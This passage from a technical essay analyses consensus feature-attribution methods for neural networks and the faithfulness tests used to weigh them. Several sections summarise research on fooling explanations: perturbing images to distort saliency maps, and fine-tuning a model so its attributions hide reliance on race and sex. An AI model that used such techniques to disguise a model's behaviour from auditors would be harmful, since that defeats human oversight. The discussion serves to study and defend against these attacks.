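| Combination (TOPSIS) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Anchor | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The combination tied for last on PAKDD2010, so it missed the goal there. SHAP's average across the five datasets is also slightly better than the combination's (2.16 vs. 2.34). Almost none of these differences are statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few predictions. SHAP ranked first on stability for almost every prediction.

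The combination's clear advantage is on complexity, where it ranked first or second on every dataset. But the complexity measure uses only the list of ranks, and every ranking of d features without ties has the same ranks, 1 to d. The measure can therefore separate explanations only by how many ties they contain, which is a poor guide to how easy they are to understand. Chatterjee and colleagues also gave the three criteria equal importance, and acknowledge that they had no particular basis for doing so.

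### Ideas from Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or computation. It keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, and often chooses which one to test next by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimate. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* applies such techniques to pixels, so the variance between methods affects each pixel's combined score. AGG-Var also uses this variance, but only to lower a feature's score.

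In the three-feature example, the mean of A and B is (0.25, 0.25, 0.4) and the standard deviations are (0.25, 0.25, 0). Adding one standard deviation to the mean gives B, and subtracting one gives A. A multiple between −1 and 1 gives a blend, and the best blend for the mixed test above uses a multiple of 1/3. Someone still has to choose the multiple, which amounts to choosing between A and B.

### The weights inherit the test

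All of these schemes require deciding which test to trust instead of which method is right. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of eight faithfulness tests can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each one, and how to combine the results into a single number. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify these choices. The weighting procedure fixes the squared error and the averaging, so the main choice left is which altered inputs to use.

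That choice can determine the weights before anyone examines the model, because different perturbations make different methods optimal, as Yeh and colleagues proved. For example, if the test removes single features and the pool contains occlusion with the same baseline, occlusion has zero error and can receive all the weight. Fitting the weights then only selects the method that matches the test. Blending is useful when no method in the pool matches the test, as with the mixture of single and joint removals above.

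Weights fitted to one test can also do badly on another. The best blend in the example, (0.333, 0.333, 0.4), beats B on squared error but ranks x3 first. Deleting its top two features lowers the output by only 0.4, compared with 1.0 for B's top two.

Even the choice of what replaces a removed feature can change a faithfulness score. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the same deletion test on a breast MRI classifier with four ways of removing a patch. When they painted patches black, HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.358 and a random ordering scored 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention layers, HiResCAM scored 0.417 and the random ordering 0.512. HiResCAM therefore looks no better than chance in the first version and clearly better in the second. However, the same two methods ranked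 highest in all four versions, and the differences between those two were within the margin of error, so the top of the ranking was less fragile than the paper's summary suggests.

Decker and colleagues partly answer this objection. After fitting the weights with blurred pixels on ResNet18, they measured infidelity with black pixels and with the image's mean colour. The faithfulness weights still beat the best single method by about 10% on both. This eases the concern about the replacement value, but the example above suggests that the number of features removed together matters more, and the paper does not describe varying that number in these tests.

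They also ran ROAD, a deletion test that removes the top-ranked pixels and fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the neighbouring pixels. They varied the share of pixels removed from 10% to 90% of the image. The table shows the average change in the network's confidence across those levels, and a larger fall is better.

| ROAD on ResNet18 | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Stability weights | −10.37 |
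| Joint weights | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Simple average | −9.57 |
| Faithfulness weights | −9.50 |

The gains carried over to ROAD only for the weights that took stability into account. The faithfulness weights beat the simple average when 10% to 40% of the pixels were removed but lost to it from 50% onwards, and they trailed Guided Backpropagation at every level except 90%. The stability weights came first, although they were fitted without removing any pixels. This is likely because Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad, the two most stable single methods on ResNet18, are also the two best single methods on ROAD, and the stability weights probably favour them. If the most stable methods in a pool were poor at finding important pixels, the same weights could do worse than a simple average.

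## Does a combined explanation resist noise and manipulation?

Rieger and Hansen averaged attribution methods for robustness as well as accuracy. If a small change to an image distorts one method's map, the other methods may keep the combined map stable. The change can be random, like camera noise, or deliberate, as when someone searches for the alteration that distorts the explanation most.

Averaging helps with random noise. In the ImageNet experiments behind the optimised weights, Decker and colleagues made 200 copies of each image, shifted every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.1, and recorded the largest change in each map. Exactly one method in the pool was steadier than the simple average on four of the five networks, and none was on the fifth. The disagreement-penalised average changed 2% to 8% less than the simple average.

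An attacker doesn't draw changes at random, so these figures say little about the worst case.

### How to change an explanation without changing the prediction

A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces joined at corners, like the corner at x1 + x2 = 1 in the three-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3. The output is continuous across a corner, but the gradient jumps, so an attacker can push an input over a corner and change its gradient sharply while the output barely changes. The table shows this for two nearly identical inputs.

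| | Input (0.50, 0.49, 1) | Input (0.51, 0.50, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Gradient times input | (0.50, 0.49, 0.40) | (0, 0, 0.40) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.50, 0.49, 0.40) | (0.505, 0.495, 0.40) |
| Occlusion | (0.50, 0.49, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.49, 0.40) |

Gradient times input loses two of its three features. Integrated Gradients barely changes, because nearly all of its path from the baseline still lies below the ceiling, and occlusion doesn't change at all. An attack on one method can fail on another because each method uses different information from the network.

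Averaging the three attributions, after scaling each to sum to one, reduces the change but does not remove it. The share of x3 rises from 0.29 to 1 under gradient times input and from 0.29 to 0.52 under the average. The increase under the average is about a third as large, but it still makes x3 the top feature.

In a real network the attacker finds the change by optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, look for an altered image x′ that minimises

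ℓ(f(x′), c) + λ‖φ(x′) − m‖²

while every pixel stays within a small distance of the original. The first term is small when the network assigns x′ to class c, the second is small when the attribution φ(x′) resembles a map m of the attacker's choosing, and λ balances the two. If c is the original class, the prediction stays the same and only the explanation changes.

To manipulate a gradient map, an attacker needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a piecewise linear network. Attackers therefore replace the ReLU with a smooth function while searching for a perturbation. Rieger and Hansen did this too, but they computed the final maps on the original network, so the distortions they report aren't artefacts of the smoothing.

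### Attacks aimed at one method

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack on one explanation method carries over to others, using a ResNet image classifier and four methods: the plain gradient, CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that also uses the last convolutional layer), MASK (which searches for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score) and RTS (a separate network trained to predict such regions). Their attack changed the predicted class while trying to keep the explanation close to the original image's, so that nobody would notice. The table shows the distance between the attacked and original maps, where lower means a more successful attack. The last column shows an ordinary attack that changes the class and ignores the explanation.

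| Map measured | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack works well on its own target and much worse on other methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer seems low, which is fair for the attacks on the gradient and MASK. But the attack on CAM also brought the MASK map from 0.28 to 0.18 and the RTS map from 0.22 to 0.13, so it partly transferred.

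Attacks may transfer more easily with text. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that attacks built on one classifier or attribution method and used on another distorted explanations more than the paper's baseline attack did, though less than direct attacks.

Rieger and Hansen ran a similar test on VGG16, another image classifier, with an attacker who knows the network's weights but not which attribution method the defender will use. The attacker tries to make the explanation of one image look like the explanation of a different image while keeping the prediction the same. They attacked Guided Backpropagation on 100 images, then explained the altered images with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the attacker's target. This suggests that keeping the method secret, or choosing it at random, gives some protection.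 A lender or a hospital could not easily use this defence, since they would normally have to say how they produce their explanations.

### Attacks on the average itself

In the harder test, the attacker knew which methods went into the average and attacked the average directly. The average combined plain gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. Rieger and Hansen also attacked Integrated Gradients for comparison but left it out of the average because it takes about thirty times as much computation. They left out Grad-CAM because they wanted methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable.

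An explanation map can resemble the target before any attack, so each score is the similarity to the target after the attack minus the similarity before it. An attack that does nothing scores 0. For mean squared error, which is a distance, a more negative score means a more successful attack. The last column shows how much the attacker altered the image.

| Map attacked | Rise in correlation | Rise in top-10% overlap | Change in mean squared error (paper's units) | Change to the image |
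|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
| Simple average | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

The average resists manipulation better than any single method on correlation and overlap, by gaps far larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. On mean squared error it is almost level with plain saliency. Rieger and Hansen note that this measure matches visible changes poorly, probably because a few extreme pixels dominate it, so I would put more weight on the other two. Still, a rise of 0.54 in correlation is a large distortion, so the average can be manipulated too.

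The comparison may also overstate the average's robustness. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, report the image changes in the last column and take the small change for the average as further evidence of its robustness. But a smaller change to the image should be expected to move the map less. The attack on the average achieved 73% of the correlation gain of the attack on saliency with under half the change to the image. The search may have got stuck because the three methods pull in different directions, which would be real robustness, or it may have needed more steps or better settings. Giving every attack the same budget would help to distinguish these explanations.

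The follow-up paper keeps the original results table, but it drops the disagreement-penalised average and presents the simple average purely as a defence. The first paper never attacked the penalised version, because dividing by a spread that itself changes with the image makes the optimisation awkward. The follow-up also reports a different attack, which aims to remove all importance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The attack reduced the square's share of the average's total score from 37% to 5%. The average therefore kept 14% of the original amount, which is far more than the 1% to 6% kept by the single methods, as the paper claims, but the attack still removed most of the square's importance.

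Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging helps by smoothing the map, much as SmoothGrad does by averaging over noisy copies of the input, but with less computation. The simpler reason is that an attacker has to change several maps at once, and a change that alters one often does little to another. This protection depends on which methods are averaged, since three that use the same gradients would be easier to attack together than three that don't.

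Zhang and colleagues had already suggested using several complementary methods as a defence, and warned that an attacker could optimise against all of them together. Rieger and Hansen's second test is such an attack, but not necessarily a strong one. There seems to have been little testing since then. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, uses their example to illustrate the ensemble defence. A stronger attacker might target the method that is easiest to manipulate and push its score onto a few pixels. In an equal average of three normalised maps, those pixels would get a third of the total score from that method alone, which is enough to rank them at the top if the other two maps are spread out.

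### When the attacker controls the model

All of these tests assume that the attacker can change the image but not the network. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) instead left the images unchanged and fine-tuned the weights of three ImageNet networks on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the explanation. One penalty pushes every map towards the border of the image. Another lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. A third swaps the explanations of two classes, so that the map for an elephant highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

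Heo and colleagues fine-tuned networks to distort their explanations. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2%, and the distortion appeared across the whole validation set, not just on single images. Fine-tuning a network to distort its LRP maps also distorted its Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps. Part of this overlap may be due to the set-up, because they drew most of their LRP and gradient maps at the last convolutional layer or block, where Grad-CAM also works. Even so, an average of the three maps would have had the same distortion.

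An ensemble protects a regulator against doctored inputs but gives little protection against a doctored model. Rieger and Hansen motivate their defence with "fairwashing", where, for instance, a company hides discriminatory hiring behind an innocent-looking explanation. They consider an attacker who can change only the input more realistic than one who can change the model. But a company that wants to hide its own model's behaviour has full control of the weights. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned an income classifier whose LRP scores gave high importance to race and sex. Afterwards, the scores gave both features almost no importance, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the new model still uses race. Testing that would require changing the race entry and checking whether the predictions change.

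### Stability is not faithfulness

An attribution map can be completely stable under disturbance and still contain no information about the model. For example, a map that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of zero. If someone added such a map to the pool, weights optimised only for stability could give it all the weight, and the combination would then contain no information about the model either.

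Conversely, an unstable map can be correct. In the two-input table above, gradient times input changed because the slope changed. Raising x1 slightly raises the output at the first input but not at the second. The method's calculation is still correct, but the attacker has found an input where a correct answer about slopes misleads anyone who wants to know which features produced the prediction.

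Zhang and colleagues showed that an attack can change a network's prediction while keeping the explanation map stable. A user would want the map to change too, so one of the paper's defences trains RTS to produce different maps for attacked and original images. The retrained version also reacted more strongly when ordinary noise caused misclassifications. Bhatt and colleagues' definition of average sensitivity allows for such changes by counting only neighbours with the same prediction. The version that Decker and colleagues optimise has no such condition, so it can also penalise a map for changing when the prediction does.

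Resistance to random noise also does not guarantee resistance to an attack. On VGG16, Guided Backpropagation had about half the average sensitivity of plain saliency in the noise experiments (0.515 versus 0.994). Under Rieger and Hansen's attack, its correlation with the target rose by 0.77, slightly more than saliency's 0.74, although the attacker also altered the image more for Guided Backpropagation.

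### Guided Backpropagation in the pool

Among the real ensemble members, Guided Backpropagation comes closest to the fixed picture. It was the steadiest single method on three of the four convolutional networks in the noise experiments. But in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), its maps changed little when the weights of the higher layers were randomised. Those layers combine detected shapes into a decision about the class, so a map that barely depends on them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

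*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* criticises that test because randomising the top of a network leaves the activations below it intact, and channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Even a good explanation should therefore keep some of its original appearance. Uninformative, noisy maps also do well on the test because they change so much, so it is a poor way to rank methods. Passing it doesn't protect a method against a manipulated model either, since Grad-CAM passed and Heo and colleagues still fooled it. I still think a map that barely changes when the higher layers are randomised is suspect, but the test alone doesn't justify rejecting the method.

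Weights chosen for stability probably favour Guided Backpropagation, judging by an experiment in which Decker and colleagues added methods one at a time and refitted the stability weights at each step. Average sensitivity was 0.52 with DeepLIFT and VarGrad, fell to 0.43 when they added Guided Backpropagation, and reached only 0.41 after four more methods. Any steady method might look good if added third, but it is hard to see how the fitted weights could have produced that drop without relying heavily on Guided Backpropagation. The published weights can't settle the question, because the paper plots only the joint weights, as boxplots without numerical values.

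Infidelity improved most when Guided Backpropagation joined the pool, and the method also did well on the ROAD deletion test, so it does find pixels that matter to the network. However, Rieger and Hansen's edge detector comfortably beat random order on a deletion test without using the network. Outlines of objects matter to most image classifiers, so a map of outlines can score well without showing what this particular classifier does with them.

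A combined map has the same problem in proportion to the weight it gives each affected map. If half the weight goes to a map that would look the same with random higher layers, then half of the combined map doesn't depend on those layers either. Anyone who optimises for stability could check for this by randomising the higher layers, recomputing every map with the combination weights held fixed, and measuring how much the combined map changes.

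## Is a combination an estimate of one thing or a blend of answers to different questions?

An average can only be accurate if there is something for it to be accurate about. Rieger and Hansen's proof supplied that something by assuming a true attribution for the input. Spelled out in full, the case for combining methods runs like this:

1. Each prediction has one correct attribution, the target quantity.
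2. Every method in the pool estimates that target, with some error.
3. The methods do not all make the same errors.
4. Therefore the combination is closer to the target than a typical method is.

This reasoning holds for five thermometers in one room. If they hang in five different rooms, their average may still be worth knowing, but it isn't a better reading of any one room's temperature. Errors that the methods share only reduce the gain from combining them. If the methods have no single target, or if some of them estimate something else, the conclusion fails altogether, because there is no one quantity for the combination to approximate.

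### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network around the input and use that model's weights as the scores. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the linear model should match the network, and in whether that model should match the network's outputs or its slopes.

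| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
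| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, mostly small sets | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Outputs |

In the three-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3, the choice of neighbourhood explains both attributions. On the straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the slope for x1 is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The single slope with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which is x1's score in B. If we shorten the path to the last stretch before (1, 1, 1), the slope is 0 throughout, which is x1's score in A. Each score is the best fit to its own neighbourhood, so neither is an inaccurate version of the other. The eight methods share a procedure, but what each one estimates depends on its neighbourhood.

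Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least d. This is because every linear model has an error of at least d at some input, so we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation to min(1, x1 + x2) is 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 + x2). Its largest error is 0.25, which occurs at (0, 0), at (1, 1) and wherever x1 + x2 = 1, so d is 0.25 for this function.

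*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* cites this theorem as part of its motivation for combining methods, since no single method works everywhere. But a weighted average of linear models is itself a linear model, so the theorem also applies to combinations. Han and colleagues' conclusion is more natural: it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

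Some methods do share a target. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that their explanations converge to the same result as the number of samples grows, so averaging them combines two estimates of the same quantity. The one-target assumption also holds for linear networks, though these least need a consensus explanation. For them, d is 0 and one set of weights fits every neighbourhood, although some of the methods multiply each weight by the feature's value.

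Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and DeepLIFT are not linear fits of this kind, though they may still have a target. DeepLIFT, for example, divides up the change in output from the baseline. It is much harder to say what Guided Backpropagation estimates, because it discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. This group includes two of the five methods in Rieger and Hansen's ImageNet average, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The average did well on a deletion test, which is evidence that it ranks image segments usefully, but not that the five methods estimate the same quantity.

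### Checking whether two methods share a target

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to a few choices. One is the value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are present. The others are the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and, for methods such as DeepLIFT, the rule for passing scores back through the network. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model".

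They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same features. A probability differs from the raw score behind it, and a pixel differs from a patch.
2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a much larger budget.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if everything so far matches.

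The steps would catch many of the conflicts that practitioners see, such as a LIME coefficient set beside a SHAP share of a probability, but not the one in the three-feature example. Occlusion and Shapley values explain the same output there, with the same features, baseline and treatment of absent features. We calculated both exactly, so there is no approximation error. Under the protocol, x1's scores of 0 and 0.5 would therefore count as a substantive disagreement, though both are correct. The scores differ because occlusion removes one feature at a time, while Shapley values average over sets of every size. That is a difference in the perturbation distribution, which Sarpong and Commey include in their principle but not in their steps. A fuller protocol should also compare perturbation distributions and paths.

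With that addition, we can also use the protocol to decide when averaging makes sense. Two methods that match on every choice compute the same quantity, so any remaining difference between their results comes from sampling noise, numerical error or a bug. Averaging reduces the noise, though running one method for longer would usually do the same. If the methods differ on some choice, the average blends two quantities.

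The principle that such disagreements reflect the choices and not the model is slightly too strong. According to the proof by Herbinger and colleagues, the gap of 0.5 between x1's scores must come from an interaction, so it reveals something about the model. Averaging the two scores gives 0.25 and hides the gap.

### Two arguments for averaging anyway

A defender of averaging can drop the claim that the methods estimate one thing and argue that a compromise is best for someone who doesn't yet know which question matters. Suppose x1 in the example is a payslip, and a loan officer may later want to know either how much the approval score would change if the applicant withdrew it (0) or how much of the score to credit to it (0.5). If the two questions are equally likely, reporting 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.0625, half that of reporting either 0 or 0.5.

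A score of 0.25 is certain to be wrong, because withdrawing the payslip changes nothing and its share of the credit is 0.5. When the officer will act on the number, a small expected squared error is a poor reason to use it. A compromise makes more sense when the scores only decide where to look first. Someone debugging a classifier, for example, wants a shortlist of features to inspect, and a feature that ranks high on either question belongs on it. Even then, combining the two shortlists would probably work better than averaging the scores, since an average can push down a feature that only one method scores highly.

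The other argument is that respected methods already average. Shapley values average over every order of switching features on, Integrated Gradients over a path, SmoothGrad over noisy copies of the input, GradientSHAP over baselines, and NoiseGrad over noisy copies of the network's weights. In the example, x1 adds 1 to the output in half of all orders and 0 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If that average is acceptable, the argument goes, so is averaging 0 and 0.5 to get 0.25.

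The difference is what the average runs over. A Shapley value averages one quantity, the change in output when x1 is switched on, over circumstances that its definition specifies. Readers can therefore interpret 0.5 as the expected change if the features arrive in random order, and they can use something else if they don't care about random orders. An average across methods runs over a list of tools that somebody happened to choose. Without further argument, the only general description of 0.25 is the expected score from a tool picked at random from that list, so the number depends partly on which tools were included. An average across methods is therefore worth reporting if one can state what varies, with what weights, and why a user would want that mixture.

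### Averages that have a meaning

Some averages over methods pass this test. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so if v₁ and v₂ are two value functions,

½φ(v₁) + ½φ(v₂) = φ(½v₁ + ½v₂)

The mean of two Shapley attributions is the Shapley attribution for the average of their value functions. For example, take two baselines in the three-feature model, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where (0, 1, 0) stands for an applicant who already has the second payslip. From the first baseline, the Shapley attribution is B, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). From the second, x1 and x2 change nothing because the first term is already at its maximum, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0.4), the same as A. The mean is (0.25, 0.25, 0.4).

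We can check this against the averaged value function. Ignoring x3, the average output is 0.5 when x1 and x2 are both absent and 1 when either or both are present. Feature x1 therefore adds 0.5 if it comes before x2 and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.25. That value is x1's share of the credit when we compare this applicant with applicants who are equally likely to have the second payslip or not. Averaging occlusion with Integrated Gradients also gives x1 a score of 0.25, but that average doesn't correspond to any such comparison.

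Rescaling the attributions before combining them changes the mixture. Dividing each attribution by its sum, as in Rieger and Hansen's procedure, multiplies the first attribution by 1/1.4 and the second by 1/0.4, so the second baseline counts 3.5 times as much as the first. The result, (0.179, 0.179, 0.643), is proportional to the Shapley attribution for a mixture of 22% of the first baseline and 78% of the second. Nobody chose these weights, which come from the model's output at the two baselines and would be different for another input.

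An average across methods can also equal a known quantity. If features interact only in pairs, the mean of a feature's pure effect (adding it alone) and its full effect (removing it alone) equals its Shapley value, because the mean and the Shapley value both include half of each of the feature's interactions. For x1, the mean of 1 and 0 is 0.5. The two are no longer equal with a three-way interaction, because the Shapley value gives each feature a third of it and the mean gives each feature half.

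A blend of attribution methods can have a precise definition and still not be worth computing. Occlusion measures the change in the model's output when x1 is switched on last. With three features, the Shapley value averages x1's contribution over being switched on first, second or last, each equally likely. The mean of the two is therefore x1's expected contribution when it comes last with probability 2/3 and first or second with probability 1/6 each. There is no obvious reason to want a probability of 2/3, which follows only from having three features and averaging one occlusion value with one Shapley value. With ten features it would be 0.55.

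The choice between mean and median also matters, because a median can lose completeness. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT are complete, meaning that their scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Their mean is also complete if the scores aren't rescaled first, though with different baselines it sums to the change from the average baseline output. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the baselines (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) each change one feature, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is a third for each feature, which sums to 1, the change in output. The median is (0, 0, 0), even though setting any one feature to zero would reduce the output to zero.

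### The average depends on the pool

If two methods return different correct answers, the average depends on how many methods of each kind are in the pool. The table averages the raw scores in the three-feature example. DeepLIFT returns B here, and so does GradientSHAP with a zero baseline and enough samples.

| Pool | Methods returning A | Methods returning B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | (0.17, 0.17, 0.40) |
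| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.40) |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | 1 | 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.40) |
| The previous pool plus DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP | 1 | 4 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.40) |

Adding one more method that returns B, such as LIME with equal weights on every on/off pattern, would change the average to (0.42, 0.42, 0.40) and put x1 and x2 above x3, even though the model and the input are the same.

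The number of methods in a combination can overstate the number of distinct answers, because many methods are closely related. Sarpong and Commey collect several equivalences. KernelSHAP equals the exact Shapley value if it evaluates every combination of features. The most basic rule for layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same result under certain conditions on the network and for small changes in the input. A pool of six methods may therefore contain only two or three different quantities, each weighted by how many versions of it researchers have published.

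Removing duplicates doesn't produce a neutral pool either. Adding pure effects to the pool of occlusion and Integrated Gradients would raise x1's average from 0.25 to 0.5, and no principle determines how many questions the pool should cover. Researchers who want to reduce noise can avoid the problem by grouping the methods by target and averaging only within each group.

### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

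Even if the methods share a target, it may be the wrong one for the user. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

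A score from a complete attribution method may not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, two models might each have one feature, x, and be explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

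Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any two ways the model might behave near the input, and any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them, sensitivity and specificity (the rule's worst-case chances of being right about each kind of model) add up to at most 1. Random guessing does equally well. The theorem has conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around the input.
- The baseline at least sometimes falls outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about. A black image or a row of zeros usually does.
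- The possible models include piecewise linear functions with the local behaviour in question. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The theorem also applies to averages, because a weighted mean of methods that are complete and linear for the same baseline is itself complete and linear if its fixed weights sum to one. A stronger result in the paper is that, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a single model that behaves that way and to which every complete and linear method gives that score. On such a model, the mean, the median and any per-input weighting that sums to one all give the same score, so combining the methods adds nothing.

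Pools that include other methods need a separate argument, because their average may not be complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, which complete and linear methods can't. Averaging the gradient with Integrated Gradients loses this information, which a reader would still have if the two scores were reported separately. For f(x) = x, both scores are 1, so their mean is 1. For a model that rises from 0 to 4.5 at x = 0.75 and falls to 4 at x = 1, the gradient at x = 1 is −2 and the Integrated Gradients score is 4, so the mean is again 1. The Integrated Gradients score can take any value whatever the slope, so the average can too.

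The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most real models. But other results in the paper suggest the problem is common. For simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could show which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. They tested each method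 separately, so a combination might do better on real networks than the theorem guarantees.

On the models used to prove the theorem, all complete and linear methods give the same score, and that score is useless for the user's question. The theorem therefore doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it for that claim. It also doesn't show that the scores are wrong. A score of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline in both models, but not the slope.

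*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reports more broadly that explanations of single predictions provide no tangible information about a complex decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The paper's remedy is to provide more than a single explanation at a single point, whereas a consensus explanation compresses several explanations into one.

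### Keeping the answers separate

The most direct alternative to a blend is to report each answer with its question. For the three-feature model, that takes two rows:

| Question | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if we remove only this feature? | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| What is this feature's share of the rise from 0 to 1.4, averaged over all orders? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two rows together show that x1 and x2 can substitute for each other, which can't be seen from either row alone or from their average. For biomedical uses, Sarpong and Commey likewise favour reporting several methods side by side and analysing where they disagree. Their reporting checklist for such a table includes the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling strategy, and any rescaling, clipping or removal of signs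 before display. A consensus explanation would need to report all of this for every method it combines, plus the weights.

A drawback is that the reader has more to interpret. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting attributions, most had no principled way to choose between them. The participants saw only the methods' names and scores, so stating which question each method answers should help, but this needs testing with users.

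If the question is specific enough, querying the model directly may be easier than using attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test for whether a model responds to a feature at all, which tries random values of the feature near the input and checks whether the output changes. By their formula, if the feature varies by up to 5% and the output never changes faster than the feature does, five queries detect a 1% change in the output 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows very quickly with the number of features that may act together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

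GRANITE, the framework from Herbinger and colleagues, tries instead to find parts of the input space where the questions have the same answer. It grows a decision tree that splits the inputs into regions and chooses each split to reduce the disagreement between two types of explanation. It compares each input only with others in the same region.

One of their toy models is 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, where X2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all inputs, the pure effect of X1 is 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel, while its full effect is 3·x1·x2. After a split on X2, both effects are 3·x1 where X2 is 1 and −3·x1 where X2 is −1. Splitting also works for the payslips if we treat them as either present or absent. Among applicants who have the second payslip, the first adds nothing on any of the definitions, and among those who don't, it adds 1, which is more useful to know than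 a score of 0.25.

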